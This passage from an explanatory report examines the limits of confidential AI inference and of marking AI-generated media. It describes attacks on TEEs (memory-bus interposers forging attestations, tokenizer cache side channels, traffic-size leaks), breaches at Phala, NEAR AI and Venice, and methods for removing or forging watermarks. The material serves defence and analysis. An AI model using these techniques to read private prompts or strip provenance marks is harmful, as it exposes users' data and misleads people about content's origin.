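A local model also leaves Maria responsible for security. Her laptop is easier to steal than a server in a data centre, and malware on it can read her mail directly. Nobody watches for attacks or updates the model unless she or the developer arranges it. Running the model locally doesn't prevent prompt injection either, and a small model may be more vulnerable to it.

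A developer can combine these approaches by letting a local model handle routine mail and sending only the hard requests to a TEE. Less data then leaves the office, but if the local model decides which requests are hard, text in the stranger's email might cause it to send more than it should. A fixed rule is safer, such as always keeping letters about debts or divorces on the laptop, although Maria would have to accept weaker drafts for those customers.

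## Where private inference has leaked

With private inference, Maria shouldn't have to trust her provider, because the hardware hides her mail and proves which code can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the aim as a technical guarantee that the provider is following its own policy. Sceptics think the hardware only makes spying harder. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* (dkg) argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially when the adversary is a company as powerful as Meta.

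If attestation guarantees that data stays private, a customer such as a hospital can send its records to any provider that passes the check. If attestation only makes spying harder, the hospital also has to consider who might want the records, how much they could spend, and who can get near the server.

### A $1,000 device on the memory bus

The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory modules, but someone with physical access to the server can still observe the encrypted data in transit. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack that does this with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up cost around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand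 parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server chips can reveal data to an observer who sees only the ciphertext. It is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a location can hold only "yes" or "no", the observer sees just two ciphertexts there, and once they learn what one means, they also know the other.

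The team used this to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations, and needed only one signature to do it. To sign, the processor works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches an entry from a table it has just computed. With groups of four bits, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit number would need 64 fetches. The team recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the processor filled the table, then matched each fetch to an entry, which revealed the bits.

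*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the team forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

Forging the processor's attestation also defeated NVIDIA's protection, although nobody had broken into a GPU. The team took an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Its signature was genuine, but the GPU it described never touched the data. Normally, software in the protected virtual machine requests a report from the GPU in the same computer, and the processor's attestation verifies that software. When the processor's attestation is forged, nothing ties the GPU in the report to the machine that receives the prompt. The team ran a language-model application without protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's check. Maria's application would have accepted such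 a server and encrypted her mail so that whoever ran the server could read it.

### Why chip makers exclude physical access

Neither Intel nor AMD treats this as a flaw in its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In an explanation of two earlier interposer attacks, Intel (2025) concedes that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore didn't plan to list the two attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

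The limit comes from a trade-off between the strength of the encryption and the amount of memory it can protect. Intel's older technology for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues. The server version can protect a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing chips with an update, so the attack will work for as long as these chips are in use.

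Leaving physical access out is partly reasonable in a large cloud company's data centre. If Maria's provider rents its servers from Google, the provider's staff can't get into the building, and a Google technician would have to attach a strange board to a server without colleagues noticing. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The exclusion makes much less sense when the provider owns the servers, because the people Maria wants to keep out can then reach them. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what this technology should protect against.

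Guards at the data centre don't fully protect Maria's mail either, because an attacker can use a genuine Intel server somewhere else, which could be in a garage. With a key from that server, the attacker can make any other machine pass as genuine. If Maria's application accepts every chip that Intel has certified, her mail is only as safe as the least well guarded of those chips.

The remedy is to check where the chip is as well as what it runs. Some services now accept only chips in known data centres, or only individually listed chips. Intel says server owners can show which servers they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Phala, a company that sells private inference, has been working with Intel and others on a shared scheme called Proof-of-Cloud. With such a list, an attacker needs an accomplice inside the data centre. Maria then has to trust the cloud company again, but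 only to guard its buildings.

### Reading a prompt from the tokenizer's memory accesses

The attack in *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) requires no physical access. The attacker controls the server's hypervisor, and could be a dishonest administrator or an intruder with an administrator's powers. Intel's TDX is supposed to keep out this kind of attacker.

The leak comes from the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens before the model runs. It looks up pieces of the text in a table, and each piece has its own location in memory. The hypervisor can't read that memory, but it manages the memory and shares the processor's caches, so it can find out which locations the tokenizer reads. An attacker who knows the location for "divorce" can then tell when the tokenizer looks up that word. Putting the model on a protected GPU doesn't help, because the tokenizer normally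 runs on the main processor.

To make a map of the table, the attacker sends prompts of their own and watches. This took about six hours in the unoptimised version. The map then stays valid until the program restarts, and one observation of each later prompt is enough. The team tried the attack on 500 single-sentence questions and 500 invented personal profiles:

| What the attacker recovered | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
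|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with complete credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Similarity here is

1 − d / max(|P|, |P′|),

where d is the number of single-character changes that turn the recovered text P′ into the original P, and |P| is the number of characters in P. The average of 91.5% hides a wide spread, since over half the questions came out perfect and 26 came out less than half right.

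Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack under laboratory conditions, against a purpose-built program on one processor core, with small models and one short prompt at a time. A commercial server tokenizing many customers' prompts at once would probably give a noisier signal. The attack worked on all three generations of Intel processor they tried, but they did not test AMD's. In November 2025, they warned Intel and six companies with an interest in private inference, including Apple, Google and OpenAI.

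The attack weakens even the modest claim that the hardware makes spying laborious. Most of the effort goes into making the map, and once it exists, each additional customer's prompt takes little extra work to read. Restarting the tokenizer often would force the attacker to keep remaking the map, but Hornetz and colleagues also describe faster ways to make it.

### Tokenizers with uniform memory access

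Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent this kind of attack if its developers follow Intel's guidance. The tokenizer's developers therefore have to make every lookup appear the same from outside the TEE, whatever the word.

Hornetz and colleagues tried a table with this property. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long, but each still took only microseconds. They considered that acceptable for short prompts, since the model takes far longer than the tokenizer. The slowdown is a bigger problem for long prompts. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a well-tuned table of the same type and found that customers waited 3.1 times as long for the first token on average.

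Lee and colleagues' own method stores the tokenizer's entries in shuffled order. To look up a word, the program reads its entry and keeps a copy. If it needs the same word again, it uses the copy and reads a dummy entry instead. An observer sees a new entry read each time, in an order that reveals nothing. Eventually the program has to reshuffle the entries, which is so slow that a simple version took 114 times as long as an ordinary tokenizer.

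The tokenizer's table never changes, however, so the program can keep several shuffled copies and use one while it reshuffles another. It also splits a long prompt into chunks and tokenizes each chunk while the GPU works on the previous one. Three of the four models then produced their first token as quickly as without protection on an Intel server with an H100 GPU, for prompts of the length that commercial services handle. The method hides which words the program looked up, but not the length of the prompt. It also doesn't protect against attacks that time individual instructions.

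A developer could avoid the problem on the server by tokenizing Maria's mail on her laptop and encrypting the tokens before sending them. The laptop would need the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without access to the server. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but not the time between packets or the size of each packet, and a packet that contains "unfortunately" is larger than one that contains "no".

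In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained classifiers on such patterns to recognise the topic of a user's prompt. They tested 28 language models from major providers. For many of them, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct. They also report high precision when only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic. This is a demanding test because a classifier that finds a fifth of the target conversations can wrongly flag only about one in 50,000 of the others if half of its alarms are to be correct.

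An internet provider, a government or somebody on the same wireless network could collect this traffic and learn that a person had asked about, say, a banned political subject, though not the exact question. Private inference doesn't prevent this, because the packets travel outside the TEE.

Speculative decoding, another speed-up, makes the pattern more revealing. The server guesses several tokens ahead using little computation, then has the large model check them together, so predictable passages arrive in bigger groups than surprising ones. A paper that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* tested four such schemes. Even when the models were set to vary their answers a good deal, its attack was right between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the scheme, compared with 2% for random guessing.

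Providers can pad every packet to the same size, or collect several tokens and send them together. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the server sends them in groups of ten, Maria gets new text every fifth of a second and would barely notice the delay. If the server also pads these packets and sends them at fixed intervals, an eavesdropper learns little beyond the rough length of the answer. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) says the company worked with several vendors on fixes. TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had made changes, but that some other vendors' models remained unprotected.

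A cache shared by several customers can also leak information through timing. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can reuse the key-value cache from the first instead of processing that text again, so the second answer starts sooner. A customer can therefore test whether someone else has sent a particular letter by submitting its opening and timing the reply. If the server takes a second to process 10,000 tokens, the difference is easy to measure.

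The attacker has to guess the opening exactly, so Maria's own letters are fairly safe, but a standard form in which only the patient's name and diagnosis vary is not. Giving each customer a separate cache fixes this. The provider then loses the saving only on text that different customers have in common, and it could keep some of that saving by still sharing a cache for public standing instructions.

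### When the attested code is unsafe

Attestation proves that a server loaded a particular program, but not that the program is free of bugs, that its settings are sensible, or that the customer's data went through it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that undermined the privacy of Meta's system. The security firm found them before launch, and Meta has since patched them all. The firm warns that attackers can exploit anything the attestation doesn't measure and any input the software fails to check. Three smaller services had such problems while serving real customers.

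In June 2026, somebody used a bug in Phala's cloud service to add a malicious script to some customers' protected machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says the script may have read secrets the machines had decrypted after starting. A worse case followed in November. According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts. The intruder came in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An open-source developer had previously reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic.

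NEAR AI's case is more troubling for supporters of the technology, because the faulty program was inside the TEE. NEAR AI uses SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. One of its administrative functions can run incoming data as code, so it is supposed to require a password. Miller reports that NEAR AI never set one. NEAR AI's own proxy was the only barrier, and a bug in the proxy let an outside request through. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used this to run code on the server.

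NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users, and chat histories and other data from 18 agents on an older system that had no TEE. On 8 November the attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode, but the report doesn't establish whether this happened.

Maria's application could have performed every check on the attestation without finding anything wrong, because an attestation typically measures software as it loads. It would have correctly shown a version of SGLang with an unprotected function, and would not have changed when the attacker's code started running.

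Supporters can reply that the openness behind attestation nearly exposed the flaw. Since July, teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing each software image that NEAR AI published. Its reviews noted in August that the function had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected it. An ordinary provider's customers could not have found this out. But teemoon missed that the function could run code and that the proxy had a bug, both of which the attacker found.

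### Isolating customers from the serving software

A more thorough response to cases like NEAR AI's is to keep readable data away from the large program that serves the model. vLLM, a popular serving program, has 146,000 lines of code and 31 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. It also relies on PyTorch, which has 2.4 million lines. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the risk using one of vLLM's old vulnerabilities. They altered the server so that it gave every request the first request's key-value cache. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, the server greeted both as Alice.

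Their system, GIFT, relies on the fact that the serving program only decides when and where to move data, and has no need to read it. The steps are as follows:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with the user's own key.
2. The serving program schedules the request but holds only ciphertext.
3. A small monitor with 5,600 lines of code decrypts the tokens and passes them to the GPU.
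4. The monitor records which user owns each region of the GPU's memory. It stops any operation that would mix two users' data.
5. It encrypts the answer with that user's key before the serving program receives it.

If the serving program passes Alice's data off as Bob's, the monitor uses the wrong key and the decryption fails. An attacker who took over the serving program, as happened at NEAR AI, would get ciphertext. In the version that also protects against the server's operator, the monitor runs in a TEE. Throughput fell by 4 to 10.7%, depending on the version and settings.

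GIFT doesn't deal with side channels, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. It tokenizes on the user's device, which happens to remove the lookups that TDXRay monitors on the server, but a shared cache could still leak information through timing, and packets would still need padding. A bug in the monitor would also be serious, although 5,600 lines of code are much easier to audit than 146,000.

### Who controls the key in Venice's encryption

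The third November case involved Venice and required no server bug or break-in. Venice sells private inference on machines that other companies run, and passes encrypted prompts to them. The protected machine has to encrypt its answer with the user's key. In Venice's format, that key is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrites it every time. Miller describes a report by the researcher KTibow that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could insert a different key and read the answers.

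An attestation prevents a similar fraud when it includes the server's public key. Venice's format protected the prompt on its way in but not the key for the answer. KTibow adds that someone in the middle could have the model repeat the conversation in its answer, which would expose the prompt too. Miller doesn't report that anyone exploited the flaw.

Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had looked at the same code and missed the problem. Miller knows of no professional audit of this software apart from a 2025 audit of dstack, a set of tools that all three services depend on. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in the software. These services may therefore have more such flaws. The larger companies' systems may have fewer because those companies have bigger security teams.

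These cases don't establish that private inference is more dangerous than ordinary inference. Miller points out that providers using TEEs carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, so they are overrepresented among the three providers removed, one of which used TEEs. But one case is weak evidence of a rate, and the theft from Phala happened on a server that wasn't using a TEE.

### Private messages and imperfect protection

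People who use encrypted messaging have more to lose from these failures than Maria does. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out that encryption gives users of services such as WhatsApp and Signal a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read their messages. AI features make that guarantee less clear. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about features that run entirely on the phone, but they doubt that a TEE resolves the conflict between AI and secure messaging when a summary needs a company's server. dkg likewise recommends that anyone who wants AI in a private chat run it locally.

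The objection is stronger for group chats. When one member asks for a summary, everyone's messages go to the server, including those of members who would have refused. If the protection fails, those members lose the secrecy they had before the feature existed.

One reply to these leaks is that most data has no such protection to lose. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), most cloud-connected devices before about 2011 uploaded their data in plaintext, so hackers, courts and the platforms could access it. Ordinary AI services still expose data in this way while the model is running. Barczentewicz argues in *Trustworthy privacy for AI* that processing in Apple's TEEs need not create much more risk than users already accept when they let an app see their data. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, he adds that a lack of privacy also does harm,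 since a person who is afraid of exposure may never ask an assistant about a worrying symptom.

Both sides can be right, because they compare the TEE with different things. For Maria's email, the alternative is a reseller and a provider that can both read everything. Attaching a device to a server, mapping a tokenizer or finding a flaw in SGLang is harder for an attacker than copying a log. For a WhatsApp group, the alternative is to not send the messages to a server, so even a small chance of a leak reduces the members' privacy.

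The argument for imperfect protection depends on people understanding its limits. If a clinic uploads records because a service is called "private", when it would otherwise have kept them on its own machines, it takes on a new risk. Companies could reduce this danger by leaving private inference features off in group chats until every member agrees, and by telling users which messages will leave their phones.

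### Measuring the cost of an attack

Better chips would settle part of the dispute. If a new generation encrypted data differently each time it was written to memory and detected replayed data, researchers could test whether the interposer attack still recovered a key. Hornetz and colleagues have published their code, so others could run the tokenizer attack on a busy server with GPUs and large models. If it recovered hardly any prompts there, the danger would be smaller than the laboratory figures suggest.

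Tests of real services would have to cover the whole route a prompt takes, including gateways and settings. Moore's method would suit this. An independent group could send prompts containing fake cloud keys to private inference services and to ordinary providers, verify every attestation it received, and compare how often someone tried the keys sent to each. The test would need many prompts over many months, and it would still miss anyone who stole the prompts but never tried the keys.

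A public prize could help test sceptics' claims about how much protection the hardware provides. A provider would place a secret prompt on a running server, give contestants the powers of a dishonest operator, and raise the reward until somebody recovered the prompt. Separate prizes for attacks with and without physical access would show how much the protection depends on physical security. The winning reward would give a hospital, for example, a rough estimate of what it would cost an attacker to read its records. If nobody claimed the prize, that wouldn't prove that the hardware guarantees privacy.

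## Marking AI-generated media and verifying it without marks

Suppose Maria's assistant draws a picture of a planned kitchen extension, and she sends it to the customer. Private inference could keep her request secret, but the customer still couldn't tell whether the picture was invented or was a photograph of the firm's earlier work. Nor could the customer be sure that a letter in Maria's name, or a voice on the phone that sounds like hers, is real.

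Supporters of marking want the software that generates content to label it immediately, while its origin is known, because anyone who examines it later has to guess whether it is artificial. As with training against prompt injection, the work of a few companies can then reach thousands of applications. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) points out that marking would also help AI developers, who need to recognise machine-made text to keep it out of their training data.

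A mark can be a signed record attached to a file, or a watermark hidden in the content itself.

### Content credentials

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. For Maria's picture, it works like this:

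1. The program that makes the picture writes statements about it, for example that an AI model generated it, and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture's data and adds this to the statements.
3. It combines the statements into a claim, signs the claim with a private key, and attaches a certificate that names the key's owner. The result, called a content credential, travels inside the file.
4. If Maria brightens the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a second signed claim with a new hash, a description of the edit, and a link back to the first claim.
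5. The customer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures, and checks that the certificates come from issuers it trusts.

If somebody then removes a supporting wall from the picture with an editor that ignores the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If they delete the whole credential, the customer gets a picture with no sign that it ever had a credential.

A valid credential proves that the owner of a particular key signed its statements about that exact data. It doesn't prove that the statements are true or that the picture shows what it seems to show. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen displaying a deepfake.

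Signed metadata can also reveal private information, for instance about a person who films police violence. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the second draft of the EU's rules for marking AI-generated media had no privacy safeguard in its section on signed metadata. The final version advises companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information.

### The green-list test

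Text pasted into a message has no file to carry a credential. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore hide a pattern in the choice of words. Before the model picks each token, the software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the strictest version, the model may pick only green tokens. Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

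A human writer knows nothing about the lists, so if they contain a share g of the vocabulary, about gT of the writer's T tokens will be green by chance. If the count is actually G, the test computes

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g)),

which is the surplus of green tokens divided by its usual random variation. Take a text of 200 tokens with g = 0.5, of which 140 are green. Chance would give about 100, with a typical variation of √50, or about 7. So z is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 100 million tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which chance exceeds about three times in 100,000.

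The z-score depends heavily on the text's length. If 70% of the tokens are green, z = 0.4√T, so a 50-token reply scores only 2.8 and a text needs just over 100 tokens to pass the threshold.

The strict version produces bad text, because after "Barack" the word "Obama" may be on the red list. The practical version adds a constant δ to the score of each green token before the software turns the scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, this multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the model picks "grey" 88% of the time. The constant hardly matters when only one word makes sense, so the mark is weaker in quotations, sums and computer code than in text where the model has a free choice.

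In a test with 200-token continuations of news articles, this version detected 98.4% of the marked texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised. It missed none of the texts in the top three-quarters for variety of word choice.

The formula can underestimate the false-alarm rate. If an author writes "Barack Obama" twenty times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", one coincidence raises the count by twenty. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) still reports more false positives from the z-score than theory predicts. A university that tested 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about three in theory, and probably more in practice.

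A designer can also compute the lists from several previous tokens instead of one. Repeated phrases then cause fewer false alarms, but the mark is easier to damage. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that changing one token makes the count unreliable for every later token whose list depended on it.

### How SynthID differs

The green list changes how often the model uses each word. If a word has a 90% chance and its only alternative has 10%, δ = 2 would lower the first word's chance to about 83%, averaged over all possible lists. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this shift by choosing each word through a tournament.

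The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It uses a secret key and the last few words to assign each candidate a random-looking 0 or 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeping a 1 over a 0 and breaking ties at random. The software assigns the winners new numbers and repeats the comparison until one candidate is left.

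In a tournament of one round with two words, a word with probability p wins with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p) × ½ = p.

The first term is the chance that the word is paired with itself, and the second is the chance that it is paired with the other word and wins, averaged over all keys. A word that had a 90% chance of being chosen therefore still has a 90% chance.

The winners still have more 1s than chance would give. If the two candidates are the same word with probability c, the winner's average number is ½ + (1 − c)/4. This is 0.625 when two words are equally likely, and ½ when only one word is possible, which leaves no signal. The detector averages these numbers over the whole text and checks whether the result is too far above ½ to be likely by chance.

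Images need a different technique. Google trains one neural network to alter an image's pixels slightly and another to detect the alteration, even after cropping or compression. In 2025 Google reported that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

### Article 50 and the code of practice

Marking has been a legal duty in the European Union since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the consolidated text of that part of the AI Act, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, a deadline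 that has now passed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

A provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which would include the developer of Maria's assistant. The developer can rely on marks that the model's maker adds but remains responsible for them. Maria is a deployer, meaning a professional user, and her duty is narrower. She must visibly label deepfakes. She must also visibly label text that she publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. A reply to a customer falls into neither category. A realistic picture of an imaginary kitchen could count as a deepfake if she passed it off as a photograph of finished work, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article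 50 of the AI Act* extends the term to places that could plausibly exist.

Source code is exempt, and so is help with standard editing, which includes correcting grammar but not summarising or translating. Some edits are harder to classify. In the examples that Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) takes from the Commission's guidelines, blurring a face and colouring a black-and-white photograph appear both as standard editing and as editing that is not exempt.

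The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It requires pictures, sound, video and documents to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. For text outside a document, such as a chatbot's answer, the watermark alone is enough. Texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words), which include many of Maria's replies, need no mark.

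Signatories must also offer a free detector and delete uploads as soon as the check is over. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may restrict text detection to journalists, researchers, authorities and other verified experts. A member of the public may therefore be unable to check whether a letter is AI-generated. Someone checking a suspicious picture also has to know whose detector to use. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories have until 2 February 2027 to help people find the right detector, for instance by putting a readable signpost to it in the content.

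By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Only 103 signed the part for providers. Most of the rest are users of AI, such as advertising agencies, news sites and the Belgian construction association. A signature doesn't prove that a company's marks work, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

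### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies, took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They also put more of the work on platforms, which must check uploaded files for a hidden mark and warn viewers if they find one. If a file has no mark but the uploader declares it artificial, or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must add a weaker warning.

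California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. The amendment also requires large platforms to show provenance data from 2027 and camera makers to offer it in new devices from 2028.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
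| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Required; the code specifies signed metadata and a watermark | Required in file metadata, with watermarks encouraged | Required |
| Visible label | For deepfakes and some published text | For content that could confuse or mislead the public | The provider must offer users the option |

### Anthropic's marks

Anthropic now marks Claude's output worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the marks to Europe. Image files get a C2PA credential. Text gets a watermark, which Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes as a version of SynthID-Text that contains nothing about the user. At first the watermark was only for new models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older ones too, and warns that on six of them the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the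 model picks words.

One of the two complaints about the announcement was that changing a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Anthropic replies that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in Google's trial on live Gemini traffic, and that Anthropic's own tests found no effect either. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts. The tournament's arithmetic supports Anthropic and Bontcheva, at least for a single word averaged over keys.

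Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the stronger complaint, that press officers who use Claude only to tidy, translate or format their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. Anthropic answers that correcting commas leaves almost nothing for the watermark to attach to, but confirms that a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. If Maria writes a letter and has Claude translate it into Polish, a detector will probably flag it, although the thoughts are hers. Anthropic accepts that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

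### How much a determined person can undo

The easiest way around a mark is to use a model that doesn't add one. The software that picks each token adds the watermarks described above, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid them by running it with different software. The code of practice encourages model makers to build the watermark into the model itself but doesn't require it, and fraudsters don't sign such codes. WITNESS had asked for stronger rules on open-weight models.

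Removing an existing watermark takes more effort. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if an attacker who knows the green lists changes 200 words in a 1,000-word text, z is still about 6.3. In general, the attacker would have to change about a quarter of the text to remove the watermark.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can withstand every attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

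- The attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the original request as well as before.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve this quality, and a long enough series of them can lead to almost any other good answer.

The proof relies on a request such as "write an essay on the French Revolution" having an enormous number of good answers. Only a small share of them can carry the mark, since otherwise the detector would keep flagging essays that were never watermarked. An attacker who moves at random among the good answers will therefore almost certainly end up at an unmarked one. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the text has.

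Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks with a small model, Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 then compared the results with the originals on a scale where −1 is a strong preference for the original and 0 is no preference.

| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, with one fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
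| EXP, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The first assumption looks safer every year because models already judge text well and keep improving. The second fails when a request has only one good answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway. However, the theorem guarantees only that the attacker can get another text of equal quality, which may no longer say the same thing. That is enough for a student who needs any passable essay, but less useful to someone whose forged letter has to contain a particular lie in a particular style. Zhang and colleagues also grant that weaker watermarks can make cheating and misinformation harder.

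Image watermarks have done no better against skilled attackers. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) attacked seven schemes, and the most resistant detector then found only 43% of the marked images. The winners of a public watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS 2024 reported erasing 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of image quality.

Forgery may be the worse problem, because a false mark can discredit a genuine photograph. A politician caught on camera would only need a version with an AI watermark to call the picture fake. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev spent under $50 to learn enough about several text watermarks to imitate or remove them more than 80% of the time. Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that a forger needs only a single marked picture to imitate one family of image watermarks. C2PA signatures are much harder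 to imitate, but someone can trick a device into signing a picture it didn't take. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer did this.

These attackers were all specialists, but credentials also disappear without any attacker, because many programs discard metadata when they convert or compress a file, and a screenshot never includes it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. That year, the publication Indicator posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content across several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests predate the European duty, which falls on the makers and professional users of AI. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

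### Detectors that need no mark

A forensic detector looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as unnatural textures in a picture or overused phrases in a text, so it can catch content from models that add no mark. But each new generator leaves different traces, while a watermark detector only has to look for a pattern that the watermark's designer chose.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media, instead of the laboratory examples that developers usually use. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine material, the best open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on laboratory examples. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Bontcheva and colleagues judged in June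 2026 that forensic detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements by themselves.

Text detectors have a history of flagging human writing as machine-written. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% on average. Newer products are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found error rates close to zero for one of them, Pangram, on passages of medium length or longer. That result covers only the models and writing styles they tested, and the company has to keep retraining its detector as models change. Unlike the designer of a watermark, the company also can't derive a false-alarm rate from first principles.

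A provider could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with this archive, which might catch even paraphrases. But it would then be storing text that it promises to delete under zero data retention, so the code makes such records optional.

### A video call with no real colleagues

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but stopped doubting after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

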